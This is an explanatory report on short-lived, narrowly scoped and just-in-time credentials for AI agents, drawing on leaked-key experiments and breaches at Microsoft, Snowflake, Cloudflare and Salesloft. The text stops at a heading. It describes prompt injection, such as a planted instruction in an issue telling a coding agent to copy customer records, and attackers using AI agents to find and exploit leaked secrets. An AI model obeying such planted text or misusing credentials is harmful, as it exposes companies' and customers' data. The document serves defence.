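# Short-Lived, Narrowly Scoped and Just-in-Time Credentials for AI Agents

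## What credentials are and why agents need them

A credential is data that an online service accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do. A password is a credential, and so is the string of characters that a program sends along when it asks a mapping service for directions. An AI agent here means a program that passes a task to a large language model, carries out the action the model selects (reading a file, running a command, calling another company's service), returns the result to the model and repeats until the task ends. Like other programs, an agent that reads mail, changes code or runs cloud servers needs a credential for each service it uses, and anyone who gets a copy of one can often do whatever the agent could do with it.

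Many agents still hold keys that never expire and that allow far more than the job requires. The alternative is to issue credentials that expire within minutes or hours, cover one resource or task, and are created only when the task needs them. Most of these practices predate AI. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent like any other running program and combines existing standards instead of inventing new ones. Engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies submitted this draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. A working group there has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, so the work is still in progress and does not have the authority of a standard.

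### The basic vocabulary

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides what that caller may do. A code-hosting site authenticates when it confirms that a request comes from a particular company's coding agent, and it authorizes when it lets that agent change one repository (a project's stored code and history). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately because one can fail without the other. A service can correctly identify the agent that sent a request without having any evidence that the person behind the task allowed it.

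An API key is a fixed string that a service gives a customer, whose programs send it with every request. A company might paste its key for a language model into an agent's settings file. Most API keys are long-lived keys, which keep working for months or years, or indefinitely, unless someone revokes them (ends their validity early). Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". They object that such a key has no cryptographic tie to its owner, conveys no identity and is hard to replace.

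A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, much as a cinema ticket does. OAuth 2.0 is the common web standard for granting limited access. Its companion specification, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one the holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. An API key is a bearer credential in this sense.

A person who wanted a printing service to print photos from another site once had to give it her password for that site. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the service stored the password and could reach everything in her account until she changed it, which also cut off every other service using that password. Under OAuth, she instead signs in to an authorization server and approves a specific request, and the server issues the printing service an access token, a string that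 stands for a particular scope and lifetime. A developer who puts a personal password in an agent's settings file recreates the problems of password sharing.

With an access token that lasts an hour, the person would have to approve again every hour. To avoid this, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one. The program sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, not to the site that holds the photos. A mail agent that still works a week after its user clicked "approve" probably uses a refresh token.

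A service that receives an access token must determine what the token allows. Hardt describes two designs for this. In one, the token is an opaque reference that the service looks up. In the other, the token contains the details and a digital signature, which the service can verify by itself. Kasselman and colleagues list the usual fields of such a signed token. For a coding agent, these fields would name the agent, the developer it acts for, the service that should accept the token, and the scope.

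A cloud role is a named set of permissions that a cloud platform grants to a program for a limited period. For example, a company could define a role that permits connections to only one test database. A program that takes on the role receives temporary credentials and loses access when they expire.

A program has to prove who it is before anyone will issue it a credential, a problem Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. The main solution is workload identity, in which the program proves its identity by where and how it runs instead of with a stored secret. SPIFFE, a widely deployed workload identity framework, collects evidence about a running process from the underlying platform, checks it against local policy and then issues a short-lived credential. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an engineer at Anthropic, applies the idea to companies that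 host many agents per customer. The hosting platform signs a statement about the agent, and the agent exchanges that statement for an access token at an authorization server that already trusts the platform's published keys.

### A coding agent and its credentials

Coding agents make a good test case because one small task involves several services. GitHub, a code-hosting site, offers an agent that takes a task from an issue (a written bug report or request), researches the repository, plans a change and makes it on a branch, a separate line of edits that doesn't change the main version.

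Suppose a software company runs a similar agent in its own cloud account. A developer assigns the agent an issue about invoices that come out wrong when an order carries two discounts. The agent starts in a fresh container, an isolated environment for one program, and opens a connection to the company that provides its language model. It reads the issue and copies the billing repository to its disk. The model proposes a change, and the agent's software edits the files, which needs no credential. The agent then runs the tests, which need a test copy of the billing database in the cloud. When the tests pass, it sends the branch back to the code host and asks a person to review the change.

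| Credential | Used for | Long-lived form | Short-lived form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model credential | Sending the issue and code to the language model | One API key that all the company's agents share | Access token for this agent alone |
| Code-host credential | Reading the issue, copying the repository, submitting the branch | A developer's personal key, good for every repository she can reach | One-hour token for the billing repository |
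| Cloud credential | Reaching the test database's network and settings | Administrator key in a settings file | Temporary credentials from a role |
| Database login | Running the tests | Shared password | Temporary login to the test copy |
| Starting credential | Obtaining the others | Private key or client secret in storage | Workload identity |

The language model does not need access to these credentials, because the agent's software attaches them to outgoing requests. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to them, since a model with a key in its input can be manipulated into repeating it.

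GitHub already offers something close to the short-lived code-host credential. An organisation registers its agent as an app, installs the app on chosen repositories, and the agent's software requests a token from that installation. One library that makes these requests is on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, and its documentation includes an example token that can only read the contents of a single repository. The tokens stop working after an hour. According to GitHub's instructions for its token-creating tool, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the user stores the app's private key among the repository's secrets. That key does not expire after an hour, and a thief who took it could request new tokens.

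### Lifetime, scope and time of issue

Whoever sets up a credential can choose its lifetime, scope and time of issue. Lifetime is the time between issue and expiry. Scope is the set of actions and resources that the credential allows. The credential may be issued months before any task needs it or, with just-in-time issue, when a task needs it.

A short-lived credential is not necessarily narrowly scoped or issued just in time. Suppose a coding agent receives a five-minute administrator token for a cloud account. In that time, a script could delete the production database or create a second administrator account that keeps working after the token expires. Most companies would probably rather leak a key that never expires but can only read one documentation folder.

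Some real systems issue short-lived but broad credentials by default. According to the documentation of Ellipsis, a company that makes coding agents, a GitHub token can access every repository in the installation unless the customer lists repositories by name. Customers can also limit the token to certain actions, such as reading or writing code, issues or pull requests. In the documentation's example, an agent that maintains a product's manual has copies of both the code and manual repositories, but its token can write only to the manual.

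The time at which a credential is issued is also independent of its lifetime and scope. The coding agent could receive its one-hour, one-repository token when the container starts, or only when it has a finished branch to submit. The token is the same either way, but in the first case it sits in the container for perhaps forty minutes while the agent runs test code and processes text from strangers. In the second case, a separate read-only token would let the agent read the repository at the start. Just-in-time issue does not guarantee a short lifetime. A service that creates a new database user for each task and never deletes any of them issues credentials on demand but accumulates permanent logins.

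### The argument in four premises

The case for replacing long-lived keys rests on four claims:

1. Credentials leak.
2. Many leaked credentials are used only after a short-lived one would have expired.
3. A task needs a small, knowable part of what its credential allows.
4. Issuing credentials on demand costs less than the harm it prevents.

Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction.

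The second claim depends on whether the token expires before a thief tries to use it. If a token has lifetime L and leaks at age a, expiry stops the thief only if the first-use delay d, the time from the leak to the first attempt to use the token, is greater than L − a. Suppose the coding agent's one-hour token ends up in a test log when it is twenty minutes old. A stranger who reads the log the next morning finds an expired token, but an automated scanner that finds it within a minute has at least thirty-nine minutes to use it. If leaks are equally likely at every age, the average time left before expiry is L/2, or half an hour for this token. A long-lived key's exposure window, the time from the leak until the key stops working, usually lasts until somebody notices the leak and revokes the key. How much expiry helps therefore depends on how quickly thieves use leaked credentials, which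 can only be determined by measurement.

The difficulty in the third claim is whether the permissions a task needs are knowable in advance. The agent clearly needs the billing repository, but halfway through the task it may find that the discount rule is in a shared library in another repository. A token limited to the original plan would then block legitimate work. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the task into a list of permissions before the agent asks for access, but their draft leaves the method out of scope. Surapani and colleagues add that the available vocabulary for permissions is crude. A typical OAuth scope, such as permission to read files, can't specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents or the point at which the task is complete.

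Kasselman and colleagues argue that issuing and renewing credentials automatically removes the manual work of tracking expiry dates and the outages that expired credentials cause. They give no figures to support this, and the issuing system can itself fail.

One premise can be false while others hold. If thieves turned out to use every leaked credential within seconds, the second premise would be false, and short lifetimes would lose most of their value against theft. Narrow scope would still limit the damage, because a token for one repository gives even a fast thief access only to that repository.

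### Why agents sharpen the question

All four claims apply to any program, and operators argued over them long before agents existed. Agents raise the stakes partly because they work fast. A person with an hour of access might open a few dozen files, while an agent can send thousands of requests in that time. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that agents can take irreversible actions at machine speed. A short credential lifetime is therefore less reassuring for an agent than for a human login.

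An agent also combines access that used to be split among separate programs. The coding agent can read source code, query a database and publish text for others to see. None of these abilities is alarming alone, but together they make it possible for private data to leave the company. Surapani and colleagues list this combination of permitted reading and a tool that transmits among the threats in their review. They also note that outsiders can write to the same mailbox or issue list that an agent has permission to read.

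That matters because language models do not reliably distinguish text they should process from instructions they should follow. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in an agent's input to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, reports that attackers have already used prompt injection to reach private GitHub repositories. The issue about discounts could contain such text if the company lets customers file issues.

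GitHub restricts both the input its own agent receives and the access it has. According to GitHub's list of risks, only people who can already write to the repository may start the agent, comments from anyone else never reach it, and it can push changes to only one branch. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent cannot reach any repository other than the one it is working in. Ordinary practice looks looser. Otsuka and colleagues cite earlier work that found 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities of their own. When agents share a key, a company that spots misuse cannot tell which agent was responsible, and revoking the key stops all of them.

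The four premises concern theft, in which a credential reaches someone who should not have it. An agent can also misuse a credential it rightly holds, and expiry protects much less against that. If the discount issue contains a planted instruction to copy customer records into the review request, the coding agent might comply, using a token that is ten minutes old, valid for the right repository and held by the intended program.

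## How soon leaked credentials are used and how long they keep working

A thief can use a leaked credential only if the first-use delay is shorter than the exposure window. Both intervals begin when the credential leaks, which is when an outsider could first read it.

Many published studies measure from when an attacker reads the key or starts searching for one, rather than from when the key leaks. Their timings leave out how long the leaked key went unnoticed, which may be minutes or years.

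### A simple model of expiry

If a leak is equally likely at every moment of a credential's life, the time left when it leaks is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full lifetime L. The share of that range longer than the first-use delay d is (L − d)/L, and it is zero when d exceeds L. The chance that the credential still works when the thief tries it is therefore

max(0, 1 − d/L)

| Lifetime | Thief needs 5 minutes | Thief needs 1 day |
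|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 0% |
| 90 days | over 99.9% | 99% |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from 90 days to one hour stops an attacker who needs a day to use it after stealing it, but barely affects one who needs five minutes. The lifetime would have to be about five minutes to stop the faster attacker.

Expiry still limits how long a fast thief can use a credential. If a one-hour token still works when he tries it five minutes after the leak, he has 27.5 minutes left on average. With a 90-day key, he has about 45 days.

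Real leaks do not happen at random token ages. If the coding agent's software writes its one-hour token to a public log as soon as it receives it, a thief who needs five minutes to use it always succeeds. If the agent publishes the log at the end of a fifty-minute job, the thief has at most ten minutes. The result also depends on how fast thieves are. If half need five minutes and half need a day, a one-hour token leaked at a random age still works for 46% of them.

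### Experiments with planted keys

To measure how quickly leaked credentials are first used, researchers leak keys on purpose. Most use a canary token, here an Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key that opens nothing of value and alerts its owner when anyone tries it. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists experiments going back to 2020 and calls such work "its own genre" of security research.

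Between January and May 2023, the cloud security company Orca Security (2023) planted AWS keys in nine kinds of places. Someone used a key from a public GitHub repository after two minutes. Keys in storage buckets (online folders) took longer to be used. Orca made 13 public buckets with names that scanners commonly guess, but outsiders found only one that way. After Orca posted nine of the names on forums and other sites, the first visitor came within an hour, and someone used a key after about eight hours. A key in Amazon's registry for container images went unused for four months. Visitors reached Orca's decoy web server within three minutes and its decoy databases within a few hours, but none of them tried the keys there.

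Clutch Security, which sells protection for the credentials that programs use, planted AWS keys on a wider range of sites in 2024. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), outsiders used the keys within minutes on GitHub and Docker Hub, a public library of container images. They took several hours on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and on PyPI, the main library of Python packages, and one to five days on GitLab, Reddit, Stack Overflow and several other sites. Nobody used the keys on npm, the JavaScript package library, or in private GitHub snippets. Orca had seen no visitors on Docker Hub a year earlier, so one experiment is weak evidence about the normal delay on any site.

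In a 2026 test reported in *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security, which makes a widely used secret scanner, placed canary tokens in one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. In the first hour, the GitHub tokens were used 43 times and the GitLab tokens twice. The Bitbucket tokens were not used at all in 48 hours. Truffle attributes the difference to how easily programs can find recent changes on each site. GitHub publishes a live stream of new commits (saved changes), GitLab lets programs filter projects by recent activity, and Bitbucket has no such filter. If that is right, the delay before leaked credentials are used could drop quickly on any site once somebody builds a better way to search it.

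The largest of these experiments on a single site is Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026). Codatus, which is developing a product that watches repository settings, put a live AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories and then made them public. It made each one private again after one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each period. The first use came at six minutes, and most first visits came around minute eight. No outsider reached the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds. Of the 139 uses by outsiders, 38 came after the repository was private again.

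The first-use delay has two parts, the time until a thief's software reads the key and the time from reading it to trying it. Two experiments in 2026 timed only the second part. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a decoy AI server that ran for five days with AWS keys in the settings files that scanners look for. In six cases, a key was first used roughly 30 to 105 seconds after it was first read, and a seventh case took 37 minutes. Only two of the six planted keys were ever used, so several visitors must have read the same ones, and matching a use on one machine to a reading on another takes some guesswork. In the firmest case, a single machine read a key and used it 74 seconds later.

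The other measurement comes from hrbrmstr (2026), a security researcher who runs decoy machines with a colleague. On 29 August, one of the decoys gave 17 sets of AWS credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds, someone was using them to try to run a language model on Amazon's service, which is too fast for copying and pasting by hand. Once software has read a key, having it expire within minutes offers no practical protection against its first use.

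### Telling thieves from security companies

Many of the outsiders who try a planted key work for security companies, which scan public code for leaked credentials. Some of these companies test whether a key works so that they can warn its owner. In *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) distinguished such tests from attempts by thieves. Pack, then an intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center, posted one canary token on GitHub and hid another in the source code of an online shop. The GitHub token triggered alerts within minutes, almost all of them from one company. Nobody used the shop's key for three days, and then someone behind a VPN, a service that hides the user's address, tested it once. Pack adds that a crawler may have collected the key much earlier.

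Orca calls everyone who used its GitHub keys an attacker, but one of the sources was a scanner belonging to GitGuardian, a company that finds leaked secrets, so Orca's two-minute figure could describe a harmless test. Orca also followed a more persistent actor, probably one person or group using two IP addresses in Mumbai, who began about five minutes after publication and tried to reach data with the key. This actor's timing is better evidence of how fast a thief moves.

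Most of the uses that Codatus recorded only checked whether the keys still worked. One operation made 126 of the 139 uses, all of them repeated checks of this kind through AWS. A host running Truffle's scanner made eight more. Only one host, with five uses across two repositories, went further and listed the account's servers and database tables. The repeated checks may come from thieves who plan to use or sell the keys later, but that can't be confirmed from the logs. Counting every use as an attack underestimates the time between a leak and the first attack, since the first thief may arrive well after the first scanner.

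| Where the key leaked | First use by anyone | Measured by | Chance that a one-hour token still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub repository | 2 minutes | Orca Security | 97% |
| Private GitHub repository made public | 6 minutes | Codatus | 90% |
| Public storage bucket | About 8 hours | Orca Security | 0% |
| Source code of an online shop | 3 days | Pack | 0% |
| GitLab, Reddit, Stack Overflow | 1 to 5 days | Clutch Security, 2024 | 0% |
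| Amazon's container registry | 4 months | Orca Security | 0% |

The last column applies the model to each delay, assuming the credential leaks at a random age. Most of the rows are based on a few keys.

### Does rotating a key every hour help?

In the press release for its 2024 experiments, Clutch Security (2024) reports that keys "rotated hourly and re-leaked" were still compromised at the same rate, and concludes that attackers act faster than even aggressive rotation. This result seems to count against short lifetimes altogether.

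Clutch re-leaked the key every hour, replacing it and then publishing the new one, so a thief always had a fresh key to find. In the model's terms, every key leaked at age zero, with its full hour left. Any thief who needs less than an hour would succeed every time, as happened on the fast sites. Even a slow thief would succeed if he used whichever key was on the page when he looked.

Some real leaks keep exposing new tokens. If a coding agent's test script prints the current token to a public log on every run, replacing the token hourly just gives the log's readers a new one each hour. Malicious software on the agent's machine can also read every token as it arrives. In such cases, somebody has to find the leak and close it.

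The experiment does not show what happens when a credential leaks once and then expires. To test that, a researcher would publish a key, disable it an hour later without replacing it, and compare how often outsiders used it with how often they used a key that stayed valid. On GitHub the difference would probably be small, because most thieves arrive within minutes. On the slower sites it should be large. In the same release, Clutch recommends adopting ephemeral identities, or credentials that exist only briefly. Its rotation result would apply equally to those if a program kept leaking them.

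### How long leaked keys keep working

Long-lived keys often keep working for much longer than a thief needs. In August 2026, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reported a test of 10,616 AWS keys that the company's scanners had found in public places over the previous four years. Of these, 9,308 (88%) still worked. Truffle could read the creation dates of 2,903 of the working keys, and their median age was 1,831 days, just over five years.

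Truffle's scanners kept only keys that worked when first found, so a key that its owner revoked within the hour probably never entered the sample. The company retested only the keys for which it had complete credentials, about one in six of the 64,024 it had collected. The 88% figure combines keys found four years ago with keys found that summer, so it is not a survival rate for any fixed period. The five-year figure measures time since a key was created, which may be years before it leaked.

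Not all of these keys are valuable. The median account behind them spent three cents in July 2026, which suggests abandoned projects that nobody has a reason to clean up. But 768 working keys gave full control of a company's AWS account. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) notes that the research does not establish that anyone had exploited the keys.

*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article sponsored by GitGuardian, reports that more than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* followed 10,000 secrets from public GitHub repositories and found 74% still valid after 31 days, though one month is too short to support the "never" in the title. Truffle's 2026 work on GitLab and Bitbucket found 80.9% of more than 22,000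 secrets still valid after six months. The groups differ in site and type of secret, so the percentages do not show a single trend over time. Leon's data suggest why they are all high. Owners who revoked a key mostly did so in the first three days, and a key that is still valid after that may well keep working for years.

Some owners mistakenly think that removing a leaked secret from a file fixes the problem. In a third of the GitLab and Bitbucket repositories with working secrets, Truffle found that a developer had replaced the secret with a placeholder. The code host keeps every earlier version of the file, so anyone could still read the secret, and it still worked.

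Websites leak credentials too. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million sites as a browser would load them, using a crawl from September 2025. They tested candidate credentials for 14 services and found 1,748 that worked, including 283 for AWS, 181 for OpenAI and 119 for GitHub, which are the kinds of credential a coding agent holds. To find out how long each had been public, they looked for its first 15 characters in crawls of the same pages from up to five years earlier. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months by the time of the crawl, so the full exposures were longer. But a single crawl is much more likely to catch a key that stays up for a year than one that stays up for a day, so the typical leak may be shorter.

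Demir and colleagues also help correct the 88% figure, because they counted the candidate keys that failed as well as those that worked. Only 19% of the AWS keys they found still worked, along with 18% of the OpenAI keys and 42% of the keys for Stripe, a payment processor. Because keys for these services have a distinctive format, the researchers conclude that the rest were genuine keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced, though some may have been made-up examples. Either way, a study that starts from working keys shows how long neglected keys last, but much less about the average leak.

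The researchers then emailed 2,435 affected site owners and outside suppliers, and about half of the exposed credentials were gone within two weeks. So credentials stay exposed partly because their owners don't know about the leak. But these owners had a university team checking for them, and a thief who had copied a key during the previous year had already had plenty of time to use it.

### What AWS does about leaked keys

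When AWS learns that a customer's key has become public, often through an automatic report from GitHub, it attaches a quarantine policy to the account user that owns the key. The policy blocks actions that fraudsters favour, including most ways of starting new servers or creating new users, but the key keeps working for everything else its permissions allow. According to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, AWS wants to limit fraud without affecting the customer's existing resources. Disabling the key could break whatever the customer runs with it.

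A quarantined key can still give a thief considerable access. Orca found that a thief could still reach managed databases and clusters if the key had permission to use them. The Next Web also describes an analysis of the published policy by Corey Quinn, a specialist in cloud costs. On his reading, a thief can still use a quarantined key to take on other roles in the account, run commands on existing servers and switch off the logs that would record the intrusion. Quinn did not carry out such an attack, but anyone can check his list against Amazon's documentation.

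The speed of AWS's quarantine also varies. In Orca's 2023 test, AWS quarantined keys as soon as Orca uploaded them to GitHub. Codatus found that the quarantine came 4.5 to 9 hours after its repositories became public. The difference may be because Orca uploaded new code, while Codatus made existing repositories public. AWS did not quarantine the keys that Orca left in storage buckets and the container registry.

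The quarantine also doesn't prompt every owner to act. Truffle found that 929 of 7,590 users with working leaked keys were under quarantine. For 112 of them, the policy was a version that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so AWS had warned the owners at least three years earlier. A credential that expires automatically stops working even if its owner never reads the warning.

### Theft carried out by AI agents

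Since July 2026, attackers have been using ARTEX, an openly published program in which several AI agents plan and carry out a break-in. Its developers presented it as a tool for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a client's systems with permission. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using it to search GitHub for client secrets, the long-lived strings that let an application log in as itself.

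In one case, an agent began searching GitHub and five minutes later was pulling data from an Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft cloud customers store secrets. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was a single observed case, not an average. Accounts differ on whether ARTEX was responsible. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general. Help Net Security reports that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and that it corrected the version and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

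The five minutes were counted from the start of the search, not from the leak. The secret may have been public for an hour or for four years before the agent looked, so the case shows how quickly software can turn a leaked secret into stolen data, but not how soon after a leak the secret is first used. Its main lesson is that agents make old leaks easier to find, because they can read through years of old code. GitGuardian's researchers gave an ARTEX agent a simulated repository with nine planted credentials, some of them hidden in old versions of files. It found eight in every run in which it investigated, and it started looking within 13 seconds even when the instructions did not mention credentials. The language model declined to use them, so the test measured only discovery.

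Attackers can also move quickly once they have a target or a stolen credential. The FBI reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In an attack investigated by the security company Sysdig, the thief went from stealing a credential to running code with higher privileges in eight minutes, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). Sysdig traces the stolen credentials to public storage buckets that held data for AI models, and says the thief then moved through 19 identities in the victim's account.

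AI agents can also attack accounts without a leaked key. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, relays a report from Google's threat intelligence team about campaigns in which agents spread login attempts across thousands of accounts to keep each one below its lockout limit. An attacker who guesses a login can keep requesting new tokens, so short token lifetimes hardly slow the attack.

### What a lifetime of one hour would stop

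A one-hour lifetime would help most against old leaks. A token in a four-year-old commit, a copied dataset or a website's code is harmless if it expired the day it was made. With that limit, most of the keys in Truffle's and GitGuardian's samples would be useless to an agent like the one in Microsoft's case. It would probably also have stopped the theft that Sysdig investigated, since the credentials were stored in a bucket of data files and had very likely been there for more than an hour.

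A short credential lifetime should also stop most thefts from places where outsiders take hours or days to look, such as storage buckets, forums and the source code of ordinary websites. That protection may shrink if attackers start looking sooner. In 2024, Clutch measured delays of one to five days before credentials leaked on GitLab were used, and two years later Truffle recorded two uses there within an hour. Both experiments are too small to prove a trend, but a delay of days on GitLab isn't guaranteed.

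A one-hour lifetime is too long for tokens leaked on public GitHub. If a thief first uses a token two to eight minutes after it leaks, a one-hour token that leaks at a random age still works about nine times in ten. A five-minute lifetime would stop many of these thieves, but few jobs finish that fast. Revoking the token automatically works better. In a demonstration by Truffle, a check found a GitHub token in newly uploaded code and revoked it 12 seconds after the upload, sooner than any outsider arrived in Truffle's own tests. This works only if someone has installed the check and the service lets programs revoke its tokens.

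A one-hour expiry gives almost no protection against an attacker who can read the agent's machine. The attacker's software tries a key within seconds of reading it and can collect the next one when the first expires. The first may be enough, because a one-hour token read at a random moment has more than eight minutes left 87% of the time, and the attacker in Sysdig's case gained higher privileges in eight minutes. Of the actions that outsiders tried with the keys from Orca's buckets, 9% were attempts to create a new user, whose access would have continued after any token expired. A token without permission to create users stops that attempt.

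Finally, a one-hour lifetime protects only the token itself, not the secret used to request it. A thief who finds one of the client secrets that attackers searched for on GitHub can keep requesting new tokens until somebody revokes the secret. The same is true of the private key behind the coding agent's GitHub token.

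## Breaches that began with an old or unrotated credential

Reports on real breaches show more about what a thief does after getting in than experiments with planted keys, which show little. The same questions apply to each breach: what the credential was, how old it was, what it allowed, how long the thief used it, and what a one-hour lifetime, a narrower scope or quick revocation would have changed.

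If the stolen credential had expired an hour after issue and everything else about the breach had been the same, the outcome would have depended on when the thief first used the credential and whether he could get a replacement, either with a refresh token or by reading the place where new credentials arrived.

### A storage link extended to 2051

On 20 July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers published a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature, a signed token that gives anyone with the link access to an Azure storage account. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by Wiz, the security company that found the link, reports that the token covered the whole account instead of just the models. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords,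 secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete all of it.

The token in the link was set to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, somebody extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported the link in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, after 35 months in public. Without the extension, it would have stopped working after less than 15 months. The expiry date prompted a decision about whether to keep the link, but whoever extended it apparently chose a date so distant that nobody would have to decide again.

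A one-hour lifetime would not have suited a public download link, which has to work whenever a visitor wants the files. A read-only token limited to the models would have solved the problem by giving strangers only what Microsoft meant to publish. Wiz describes possible attacks, such as planting malicious code in models that other researchers download, but reports no actual theft.

Microsoft also missed a chance to revoke the token. Microsoft (2023) acknowledges that its own scanner had detected the link, but that the company wrongly treated the finding as a false positive. Revoking this kind of token is disruptive because Azure keeps no record of each one. The owner has to replace the account key that signed it, which disables every other token signed with the same key.

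### Snowflake logins stolen years earlier

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024, thieves logged in to its customers' accounts, copied the data and offered it for sale. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims, though other coverage of the same investigation calls the 160 customers potentially exposed. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated and found that the activity began on 14 April, according to TechTarget.

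The thieves used Snowflake customers' own logins, most of which infostealers (malware that copies saved passwords and similar data) had taken from infected computers. According to TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, some of the logins were stolen in November 2020 and still worked about 41 months later. Mandiant and Snowflake found that at least 79.7% of the accounts used in the campaign had a known earlier exposure.

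Changing the passwords once a year would have been enough to block the oldest of these logins. Short sessions alone would not have helped, because the thieves had the passwords and could log in again. In Dark Reading's *Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues*, Mandiant's Austin Larsen says multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login such as a code from a phone, would have prevented the compromises. An unattended program can't type in such a code, so the nearest equivalent for an agent is probably workload identity, which leaves no password for the malware to copy.

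The press accounts don't say how many victims lost data through logins from 2020 and how many through recent ones. If a computer was still infected in 2024, the malware could have copied a new password as easily as the old one.

### Four credentials that Cloudflare believed were unused

In October 2023, an intruder broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Okta customer, reported that the intruder used a token taken from Okta to enter Cloudflare's systems on 18 October. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach, and then set out to replace every leaked credential.

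Cloudflare failed to rotate four credentials out of thousands because it mistakenly believed they were unused, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. One was a token that gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which holds its internal wiki and bug reports. Another was an account used by the planning software Smartsheet, which had administrator rights over the bug database. The other two gave access to the source code repository and a separate AWS environment.

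An attacker began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after they leaked, and entered the Atlassian system the next day. On 16 November he used the Smartsheet account to create a user that looked like an ordinary employee, to keep access if Cloudflare disabled the stolen account. On 22 November he installed a remote-control tool on the server. Cloudflare's staff received an automatic alert the following afternoon and disabled the Smartsheet account within 35 minutes, but the attacker's last known activity came 18 hours later. He had viewed 202 wiki pages and 120 code repositories. Cloudflare found no access to customer data, but it replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems to make sure he was gone.

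Any credential with a lifetime under 27 days would have expired before the attacker tried it. Under the model in the previous section, a 90-day credential that leaked at a random age would have had a 70% chance of still working. Replacing the four credentials in October along with the rest would also have kept the attacker out. Narrower scope would have helped less. Without administrator rights, the attacker could not have used the Smartsheet account to install the remote-control tool, but could probably still have read bug reports.

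The attacker may have waited the 27 days more out of patience than need. Someone used the first Okta token at Cloudflare on 18 October, the day Cloudflare gives for the breach itself. A thief who sees that a credential has no expiry date has little reason to hurry, but one who knows it lasts an hour might use it at once. Estimates based on delays in past breaches therefore probably overstate how many thieves a short lifetime would stop.

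### The theft from Salesloft's chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to the customers' other software, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support requests. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, issued by each customer's account. In August 2025, thieves used the tokens to enter the accounts of hundreds of companies.

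The break-in had started about five months earlier, on 22 March according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the page where the company posted its updates. Between March and June, the intruders used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. They searched for secrets using personal access tokens, which are GitHub keys tied to a user's account. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into GitHub. The summary of Mandiant's finished investigation mentions the personal access tokens but not their age or how the intruders obtained them.

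From 8 to 18 August, the thieves copied data from one customer's Salesforce account after another. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, because the thieves searched the copied records for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News counted 22 that had confirmed they were affected.

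According to Cloudflare (2025), which was among the victims, the thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August. They spent parts of the next four days listing the kinds of records it held, counting them and checking how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they used a bulk export to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

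#### What would have stopped it

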